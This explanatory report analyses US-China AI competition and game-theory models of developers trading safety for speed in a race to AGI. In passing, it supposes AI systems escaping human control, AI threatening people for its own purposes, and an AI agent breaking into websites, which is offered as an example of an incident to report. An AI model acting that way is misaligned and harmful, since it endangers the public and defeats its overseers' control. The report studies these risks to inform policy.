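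In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks. Translators often render the term as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include any large language model. The Politburo may have endorsed the broad race, or it may only have been reacting to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

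A government's actions are better evidence of its aims than an ambiguous phrase. *The three main doctrines* cites reports that the Bank of China announced a 1-trillion-yuan investment (about $140 billion), and that Beijing told leading AI figures to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice is a small step towards the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues find missing. Both measures would also make sense if Beijing simply regarded AI as a valuable industry.

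China may also be emphasising applications because American export controls limit its supply of the advanced chips needed in large numbers to train the largest models. If that is the reason, AI Plus reflects China's circumstances more than its wishes, and a better supply of chips could change its goals. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

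This evidence shows that China has companies in the broad race and a government that encourages AI in general. It does not show a state programme to reach superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. But a sceptic could say much the same of the US government, since the one body that asked for a state race to AGI was advisory. The evidence is stronger that companies are racing to AGI than that either government is.

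### Hidden aims and self-fulfilling beliefs

Public documents are weak evidence that a government is not pursuing a goal. For about 20 years after the American moon landing, the Soviet Union maintained that it had never been racing to put a person on the moon, although it had built a lander and a giant rocket that failed on all four of its test flights. China could also be hiding an AGI programme, though it would be hard to conceal the large data centres and the work of the country's best-known researchers that such a programme would need. Documents can also overstate an aim, since a commission that wants money from Congress gains by sounding alarmed.

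A mistaken belief in a race can start one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is racing to AGI. It would lose 10 units if caught unprepared. Hurrying would prevent that loss but lead to a loss of 2 units from spending and accidents. Waiting has an expected loss of 1 unit, so the government waits. Then a politician in the rival country calls for a new Manhattan Project, and the government raises its estimate to 30 per cent. Waiting now has an expected loss of 3 units, so the government hurries. Its rival sees this, raises its own estimate and hurries too, although neither wanted to race at the start.

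People who are convinced that the race is real can see safety as a reason to win it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because it could then "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra alignment work. A developer could pause for six months and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two weeks. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse America's terms, and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. The plan also depends on keeping a large lead over a rival with strong reasons to catch up once the race is on.

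### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, during Biden's presidency. A new series of talks, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, began in the United States in September 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the new talks as part of wider consultations on trade.

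After the White House summit later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue but gave it different names. It is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one, ChinaTechNews reports. The two descriptions are otherwise nearly the same, and both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. The disagreement is less significant than it looks, because the American name reflects one man's preferred wording and doesn't show that the two powers were negotiating over superintelligence.

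Bessent described the purpose more fully in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two governments can do this while they race, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

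Much of the incident channel has yet to be set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. A company that has to report its accidents has a little more reason to prevent them, so the channel could do some good even if nobody used it in a crisis. McGuire thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most that was possible given the relationship between the two countries.

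The United States and China kept competing while they held talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN.

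Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go much further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that the new understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. "Involved" is also vague, since a commander who launches a drone is involved in the attack even if the drone picks its own target an hour later.

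## Models of a race to be first to artificial general intelligence

Researchers have used game theory to work out how much safety competitors would give up to reach AGI first. Unlike A and B in the example, who were equally skilled and could only keep or cut safety, competitors in these models may differ in skill, choose how careful to be, or change speed during the race. Most of the models assume that coming first is worth far more than coming second, and their results depend heavily on that assumption.

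### Racing to the precipice

Later researchers often start from the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from an Oxford University institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, a number that stands for its skill at building AI.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
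3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is a number between 0 and 1.

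A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can represent anything that makes losing bad for a team, not only hatred. A company that likes its competitor but would go bankrupt if the competitor won also has high enmity. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, such as a team that really believed the slogan "Better dead than Red".

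Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level lower than s minus the lead. The follower would then win, and its expected payoff would be just under s − lead. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). So the follower holds back as long as

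s × (1 − enmity) ≥ s − lead,

which simplifies to s ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the result is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it works out as follows:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff from overtaking | Follower's payoff from letting the leader win |
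|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| **0.4** | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **0.2** | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match in every row, so the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking. In the first two rows, the follower would cut its own safety and win if the leader were any more careful.

The lead will often be smaller than 0.2. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent when enmity is 1, 35 per cent when it is 0.4 and 19 per cent when it is 0.2.

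Armstrong and colleagues think their model could apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. The competition over drones mostly lacks this advantage. A state whose rival fields a better drone can usually copy it or find a counter, so in the model its enmity is low even if the two governments detest each other. It could be careful even if its lead were small.

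### What the teams know, and how many there are

Capability ranges from 0 to a maximum that Armstrong and colleagues vary. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so skill matters more than skipping precautions when the maximum is high. When the maximum is close to zero, skipping precautions decides the race, and no team takes any.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams usually take more risks when they know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

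| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, not even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing and are both completely safe, a team that gives up 0.1 of safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent, but a win then has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Its chance of winning without a disaster falls slightly, from 50 to 49 per cent, so it does better to stay safe. A leader that can see a rival just behind it, however, has to cut safety to stay ahead.

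In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the truth, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test results for their new models, so they are probably nearer to the bottom row.

Openness is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own capability. If enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when everyone's capability is public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own.

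Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

### A catastrophe that falls on everyone

The newer models reach different conclusions about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make competitors hold back, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a rival will do.

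Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that countries should race to AGI, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so both race. But suppose that a race, even by one side alone, exposes both to an expected loss of 1.5 from AGI that escapes control. One side's payoffs are then:

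| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −1.5 |
| **Race** | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A side now does better by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same, because 3 is more than 2.5, but it still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and the players may end up in the worse one because neither trusts the other.

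In 2025 Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND found that mutual restraint can become stable in this way. According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, this requires the expected loss from misaligned AGI to exceed the advantage of moving first. In the table, the loss of 1.5 exceeds the 1 that a side would otherwise gain by racing alone.

If the rival is racing anyway, the possible catastrophe lowers the payoff of both of a side's options by 1.5, so it doesn't affect the side's choice. Tan models this situation with two players who can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy it is the leader, who pays the cost of deployment and takes the whole prize if the AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

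Suppose the cost of deployment is 8, the chance that the AGI is safe is 80 per cent, and a catastrophe would do 100 in harm to each player. The expected harm to each is then 20, whoever deploys. If the prize is worth 20, the leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 20 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower's is −20, so both expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose less.

Both sums include the expected harm, so it cancels out when a player compares them, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". With these numbers, leading beats following whenever the prize is worth more than 10, however harmful the catastrophe would be. But the leader gains only if the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. If a catastrophe would do 200 of harm to each player, the region stretches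 from 10 to 60, because the greater danger makes going first more harmful without reducing the incentive to do it.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the race to AGI, waiting gives no protection if the rival deploys an unsafe system.

The result depends on the rival being about to deploy. In the example, both players would get 0 if neither deployed, which is much better than −12, so a player who was sure that its rival would wait would also wait, as in the RAND researchers' model. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way, and cites as evidence that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. But they might equally have sped up because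 their leaders thought the warnings were exaggerated.

A player has more reason to deploy if it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose each player thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Letting the rival go first then adds 10 to the expected harm, which is more than the cost of deployment, so each player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified competing partly by the dangers of leaving AGI to others. They may all be sincere, but at most one of them can be right that its own AGI would be safer than the others'.

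Tan considers two ways to change the incentives. The first is to share the prize. The suicide region in the example would disappear if the follower received about 42 per cent of the prize, and with equal shares there would be no reason to go first. The second is to make the leader put up money that it loses if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. The sum would have to be twice the harm to one player to make the leader act as though it cared about both players' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the harm of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still help.

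Monitoring a rival's progress can make the race safer or more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is years behind can slow down and still finish first, but a follower that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

Tan suggests that the model could also apply to autonomous weapons, but it would do so only if the winner took most of the prize and a failure harmed every competitor. Competition over most drones meets neither condition. A failure of AI in nuclear command would harm every competitor, but no state wins a lasting prize by automating its warning system first.

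### Slowing down together

Competitors may behave better if they can respond to each other during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full racing. A safety threshold rises over time, and while the more advanced firm is above it, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

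The outcome depends on how high that risk is. If it is low, the firms race, and they cannot sustain permanent restraint when neither is ahead. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, endless racing is no longer stable, according to a summary by the economist Li Gan.

Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in this model but not in Tan's. This is probably because a firm in this model can pause and still respond if its rival speeds up again, whereas in Tan's a single deployment ends the game.

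When the firms are equally advanced, they pause only if they are not too far above the safety threshold, and otherwise they race. An agreement to slow down may therefore have to come before the firms have built systems far more powerful than they know how to control. Firms are also more likely to pause if safety research progresses faster or if they place more value on future profits.

Gan adds that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite because teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot later reward a rival's caution. Firms that take turns choosing whether to slow down or speed up, by contrast, need to see what the other is doing. Han and colleagues model a race over many rounds and find that its length also matters.

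### Putting numbers on the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how quickly three frontier developers would go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. It uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

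Moving more slowly gives safety research more time, but it also means living with dangerous systems for longer. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's potential gains. A developer that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, which makes up half of the value at stake.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
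|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three race, but early arrival matters half as much** | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| **Three compete, but early arrival does not affect who wins** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **One speed rule binds all three** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **One speed rule, with a delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Two developers race** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
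| **Four or five developers race** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In the contest in the top row, a developer a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. The contest is therefore far from winner-takes-all, but this fairly modest advantage for the leader is enough to produce a very fast race.

The three developers in Gan's model race partly because they want the prize and partly because each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The other two bear the rest. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If each developer first has to count all of the danger it creates, removing the contest eliminates only 39 per cent of that difference. The two causes reinforce each other, so there is no single correct figure for how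 much of the danger comes from the prize.

One developer can do little by itself to reduce the risk. If it cuts its spending on capability to 0.06 per cent, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Gan also expects the White House Accord of September 2026 not to slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed.

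More safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, but developers offset part of this benefit by going faster. If all three developers used 25 per cent of their computing power for safety, they would raise the share used for capability to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent.

Complete openness would slow developers down as much as a common rule would. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face all the danger that its research created. In practice, developers would delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read what they published.

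The figures in the top row are assumptions, so the comparison between rows is more useful than any one number. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to spend 50 per cent on capability. With an assumed risk of 25 per cent in a race, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. If the contest is removed first, that step accounts for 69 per cent of the improvement. If the assumed risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest makes developers choose to spend 50 per cent on capability. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although Gan thinks the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

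In Gan's model, the benefit of slowing down also depends on safety research. If that research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a related argument from supporters of racing, who say alignment research depends on having more capable models to study and perhaps to do the research. If that is mostly true, a slower race would improve safety less than Gan calculates.

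Gan's finding that more developers make each one race harder broadly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues. He also cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. However, Gan finds that if every new developer adds its own danger, each may spend less on capability, though the total risk still rises as the number of developers goes from one to five.

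### Whether the winner would take nearly everything

The danger in these models depends on how much better it is to come first, so a race to AGI would be much less dangerous if the loser kept most of what it cared about. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has an 80 per cent chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and none when enmity is 0.2. In Tan's example, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets 42 per cent of the prize. In Gan's model, halving the effect of early arrival lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

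The argument that it would not is based on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, AGI could do most or all human work, and large numbers of AGI systems could speed up research and economic growth. The state that controlled them would turn its economic and technological superiority into military superiority. Feedback loops could make even a lead of a few months overwhelming.

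Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to spend part of its lead on safety, accepts this argument. He predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Armstrong's formula partly supports Aschenbrenner's plan, because a leader's safety rises with its lead. But the race may also raise enmity by making each side more afraid of losing. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.4 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Enmity would also be high among the officials who, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned, might risk losing control of AI rather than accept defeat.

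Fearon disputes that losing the race would be so bad for a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. A country with AGI could safely invade a nuclear-armed rival only if it could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons first or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

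To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could add decoys and move its weapons at random. Even an attacker with excellent AGI might be unable to estimate its chance of success. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might work for a while, but the defender could isolate that system from outside networks and repair the damage.

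Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be just as hard, because bombs need not arrive by missile. A state could smuggle them into enemy cities or release them from underwater drones near ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of worries about American missile defences. If Fearon is right, fear of falling behind in AGI could lead states to build more autonomous weapons.

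Fearon's example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny beside that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States, for all its wealth, has not persuaded it to give them up. Economic growth from AGI, however large, would not change that. New weapons would also take time to matter, because people have to build factories and reorganise armies before they can use even a brilliant design.

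Fearon's argument is strong against the claim that the first state with AGI could conquer everyone. It is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, which a state with AGI-driven forces might be able to defeat. Fearon also sets aside capabilities such as mass mind control, arguing that if AGI can do anything, there is nothing left to discuss. That is sensible for planning, but people who fear superintelligence are often worried about abilities that nobody has thought of yet. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people for purposes of their own, so his argument lowers the expected gain from winning the race but doesn't show that the race is any safer.

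Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would allow complete domination, but their case against racing doesn't depend on this. They argue that even if AGI did confer a decisive strategic advantage, racing would increase the likely winner's risk of facing a preventive war and of losing control of its AGI. They think racing could make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but that a country can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. If AGI conferred no decisive advantage, the losers could join forces and might catch up in time.

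Governments' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. A government that wrongly believed AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage would act like a high-enmity team in Armstrong's model and cut safety precautions.

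Nuclear weapons can't stop OpenAI from losing its customers to Anthropic, or the other way round. A company's prize may therefore be closer to winner-takes-all than a nuclear power's, although customers can switch to a later model and staff can take ideas to a rival. Gan's model of a partial commercial advantage probably describes the companies better than a model in which the winner rules the world.

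### Could a faster race be more stable?

Sarah Kreps, also in the RAND collection, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States will know that something powerful is coming but not how far along their rivals are. They may assume the worst and arm themselves or strike first. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and fairly open transition to AGI would shorten the dangerous period.

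She also thinks AGI itself could help keep the peace. A government might use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect both economies. If rival governments tested their separate systems with shared methods, their forecasts might become more alike, and the governments would be less likely to start a war by misunderstanding each other.

Her argument works only if outsiders can follow progress, for instance through published test results and signs of how much computing power a developer is using. Competitors have reasons to hide this information, and Kreps herself calls openness a "genuine prisoner's dilemma" because a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that does not. Openness could also intensify the last part of the race, since the leader in Armstrong's model and the follower in Tan's both cut safety when they can see that a rival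 is close.

Miles Brundage, in the next chapter of the collection, sees speed as the danger. He argues that competition between companies already leads them to cut corners, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable and governments use it for national security. Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the uncertain period that worries Kreps will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

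Kreps is mainly concerned with war between states. A faster race might reduce that danger but leave developers less time to test their systems, including the ones that governments would rely on in a crisis.

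## Models of a race within one application

Most models of the race to AGI have a single prize at the end. A race within one application may also have a final prize, but competitors usually earn rewards along the way. An arms maker, for instance, sells this year's drone while it works on next year's. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) included both kinds of reward in a model of a race for supremacy "in a domain X". X can be any use of AI, such as air combat or medical diagnosis. They found that the temptation to cut safety depends largely on how long the race lasts.

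### Rounds, income and a final prize

Two developers have to complete a number of development rounds. In each round, a developer either follows its safety procedures or skips them. Skipping them saves money and speeds up the work, but may lead to a disaster that wipes out all the developer's gains.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main examples |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | Rounds needed to finish the race | 100 or 1,000,000 |
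| **b** | Income that the two developers share in each round | 4 |
| **B** | Final prize | 10,000 |
| **c** | Cost of safety procedures in each round | 1 |
| **s** | Speed of a developer that skips them (a safe developer's speed is 1) | 1.5 |
| **p** | Chance of disaster for a developer that always skips them | Varies |
| **f** | Chance that someone catches an unsafe developer, which then loses that round's income | Varies |

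With these numbers, an unsafe developer finishes a 100-round race in about 67 rounds. The two developers split each round's income in proportion to their speed. Two safe developers each get 2 and spend 1 on safety, leaving 1, while two unsafe developers each keep the full 2. If only one cuts safety and nobody catches it, it gets 2.4 and its rival is left with 0.6 after spending on safety. A developer that cuts safety half the time runs half the risk of disaster of one that always does.

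The teams in Armstrong's model work out their best choice in advance. Han and colleagues instead use evolutionary game theory. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs, and those who do badly tend to copy the strategies of those who do better. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round.

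### Short races

A race is short in this model if the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than the income from each round (B/W is far above b). In the 100-round race, the prize comes to 100 per round and the income is only 4, so the calculations below omit the income.

Two safe developers share the prize and average 50 a round each. Two unsafe developers share the same prize but finish 1.5 times as fast, so each averages 75 a round without disasters and 75 × (1 − p) when disasters are possible. An unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 150 × (1 − p), while the safe one gets nothing.

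Developers as a group therefore do better by keeping safety when

50 > 75 × (1 − p),

which means that p is greater than 1 − 1/s, or about 0.33.

But imitation may not lead them to keep it. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. Keeping safety then earns it 25 on average and cutting safety earns it 112.5 × (1 − p). Safety tends to spread only when

25 > 112.5 × (1 − p),

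which means that p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78.

These two thresholds divide short races into three zones:

| Zone | Chance of disaster | Each gets if both are safe | Each gets if both are unsafe | Average from keeping safety | Average from cutting safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Innovation** (below 0.33) | 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 90 |
| **Dilemma** (0.33 to 0.78) | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 45 |
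| **Compliance** (above 0.78) | 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 25 | 11.25 |

In the innovation zone, developers skip safety precautions and are better off for it, so Han and colleagues think safety rules would do harm. In the compliance zone, the danger is so great that developers mostly take precautions without any rules. Regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone, where developers skip precautions even though they would all earn more by taking them. Regulators therefore have to know roughly how dangerous a technology is and how much time its developers save by skipping precautions, both of which are hard to estimate before anyone has built it.

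If cutting safety tripled a developer's speed, the thresholds would rise to 0.67 and 0.89. With five developers and the original speed gain, the lower threshold would stay at 0.33 but the upper one would rise to 0.94. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will cut safety and win.

Being conditionally safe doesn't help in a short race. After one round, the unsafe developer is half a step ahead. The conditionally safe developer then cuts safety too, but the two now move at the same speed, so the unsafe developer keeps its lead and wins the prize. Catching unsafe developers doesn't help much either, because the offender loses only its share of an income of 4 while it pursues a prize worth 100 a round.

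The case for leaving developers alone in the innovation zone has two weaknesses. First, Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so they do not count harm to users or bystanders. A weapon could be in the innovation zone because its failures kill foreign civilians but do almost no harm to its maker. Second, the zone exists only because they measure payoffs per round, which rewards developers for finishing early. If they used total payoffs instead, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any level of risk.

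### Long races

In a race of 1,000,000 rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so the income of 4 a round matters far more (B/W is far below b). If nobody is caught, two safe developers earn 1 a round each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − p) each. Developers as a group therefore earn more by being safe if p is above 0.5.

A conditionally safe developer can now protect itself, because an unsafe rival takes advantage of it for only one round out of a million, and after that the two are level. Han and colleagues set the chance of disaster at 0.6 in both races. Unsafe developers took over in the short race, while safe and conditionally safe developers took over in the long one.

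Getting caught also matters more in a long race. When unsafe developers are never caught (f = 0), conditionally safe developers tend to take over from them if p is above 0.25. When unsafe developers have a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round (f = 0.5), that threshold falls to 0.17.

In a long race, developers may also be more careful than is in their own interest. If nobody catches unsafe developers and p is between 0.25 and 0.5, conditional safety spreads even though developers would all earn more by cutting safety. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this range. This advice again ignores harm to anyone else, and it depends on an odd feature of their formula, which assigns no risk of disaster to a conditionally safe developer that starts cutting safety to match an unsafe rival. If that developer did bear the risk, conditional safety would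 spread only when p was above 0.5, and developers would no longer be too careful.

Competition over loitering munitions resembles a long race, because each new munition design brings in some money and some military advantage. A race to AGI resembles a short race if the developers think they are close to the end. But the model doesn't include any measure of how many tasks the AI can do. Han and colleagues treat AGI as another target that developers could reach in one race, though they concede that it would require solving many smaller problems, each of which might have its own race.

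Developers may also disagree about how long a race is. Han and colleagues cite surveys in which AI experts disagreed widely about when the technology would reach various goals. Two developers with the same technology may behave differently if one thinks the finish is 100 steps away and the other thinks it is a million.

### Shared risk, penalties and rewards

Han and colleagues report that their results for short races don't change if a disaster also harms the safe developer. However, the safe developer in their model can lose only what it has earned from the race, which is almost nothing in a short race against an unsafe rival. The catastrophe in Tan's model is much more severe because it does the same enormous harm to both players, whatever they have earned.

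In long races, shared risk makes developers cut safety more often. When risk is shared, a disaster takes away some of a safe developer's income, while the unsafe developer loses no more than it would otherwise, so safety becomes less rewarding. Han and colleagues welcome this result because developers who were too careful become less so and earn more. They would have less reason to welcome it if they counted harm to other people.

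The same researchers studied ways to influence short races in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). They say that the risk in a race to lead one area of AI falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone, whereas climate change endangers all parties together. They assert this about AI risk and do not derive it from their model. It also matters whether the risk falls on developers or users, because a developer has much less reason to prevent harm to its users than harm to itself, unless the users can sue it or buy from someone else.

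The incentives in this study come from other developers. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but doing so also slows the safe developer down. If the penalty is severe enough to stop both, a developer can no longer win the prize by cutting safety, and safety prevails throughout the dilemma zone. But this is an inefficient way to enforce the rules. It can also be harmful in the innovation zone, where it may prevent risk-taking that would have made developers better off.

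A safe developer can instead help another safe developer move faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Han and colleagues find that in several situations such rewards make development faster and safer, and that they don't lead to over-regulation as penalties can. Two companies that make drone software for the same army could plausibly share test results. Companies from rival countries are much less likely to, because their governments don't want to help the other side move faster.

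### People playing the race

In these models, a developer that faces a greater risk of losing its own gains has more reason to be careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this by having pairs of people play a version of the race. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. A player who always chose unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of a setback, depending on the group.

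Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often players cut safety, and many cut it even when the risk was at its highest. Players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers had measured separately, also made no significant difference.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players cut safety more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. The researchers had not planned this analysis of 338 participants, so other experiments need to confirm it. The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to cut safety, because a setback could affect only a player who won or tied, so a losing player risked nothing unless they caught up.

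If the results hold up, the risks competitors run themselves may restrain them less than the models suggest. An army might react more strongly to a rival fielding an untested drone than to its own accident rate. However, the participants were only playing a game for a short time. An official who would have to explain a fatal accident might take a 90 per cent risk more seriously.

### Weapons that endanger both sides

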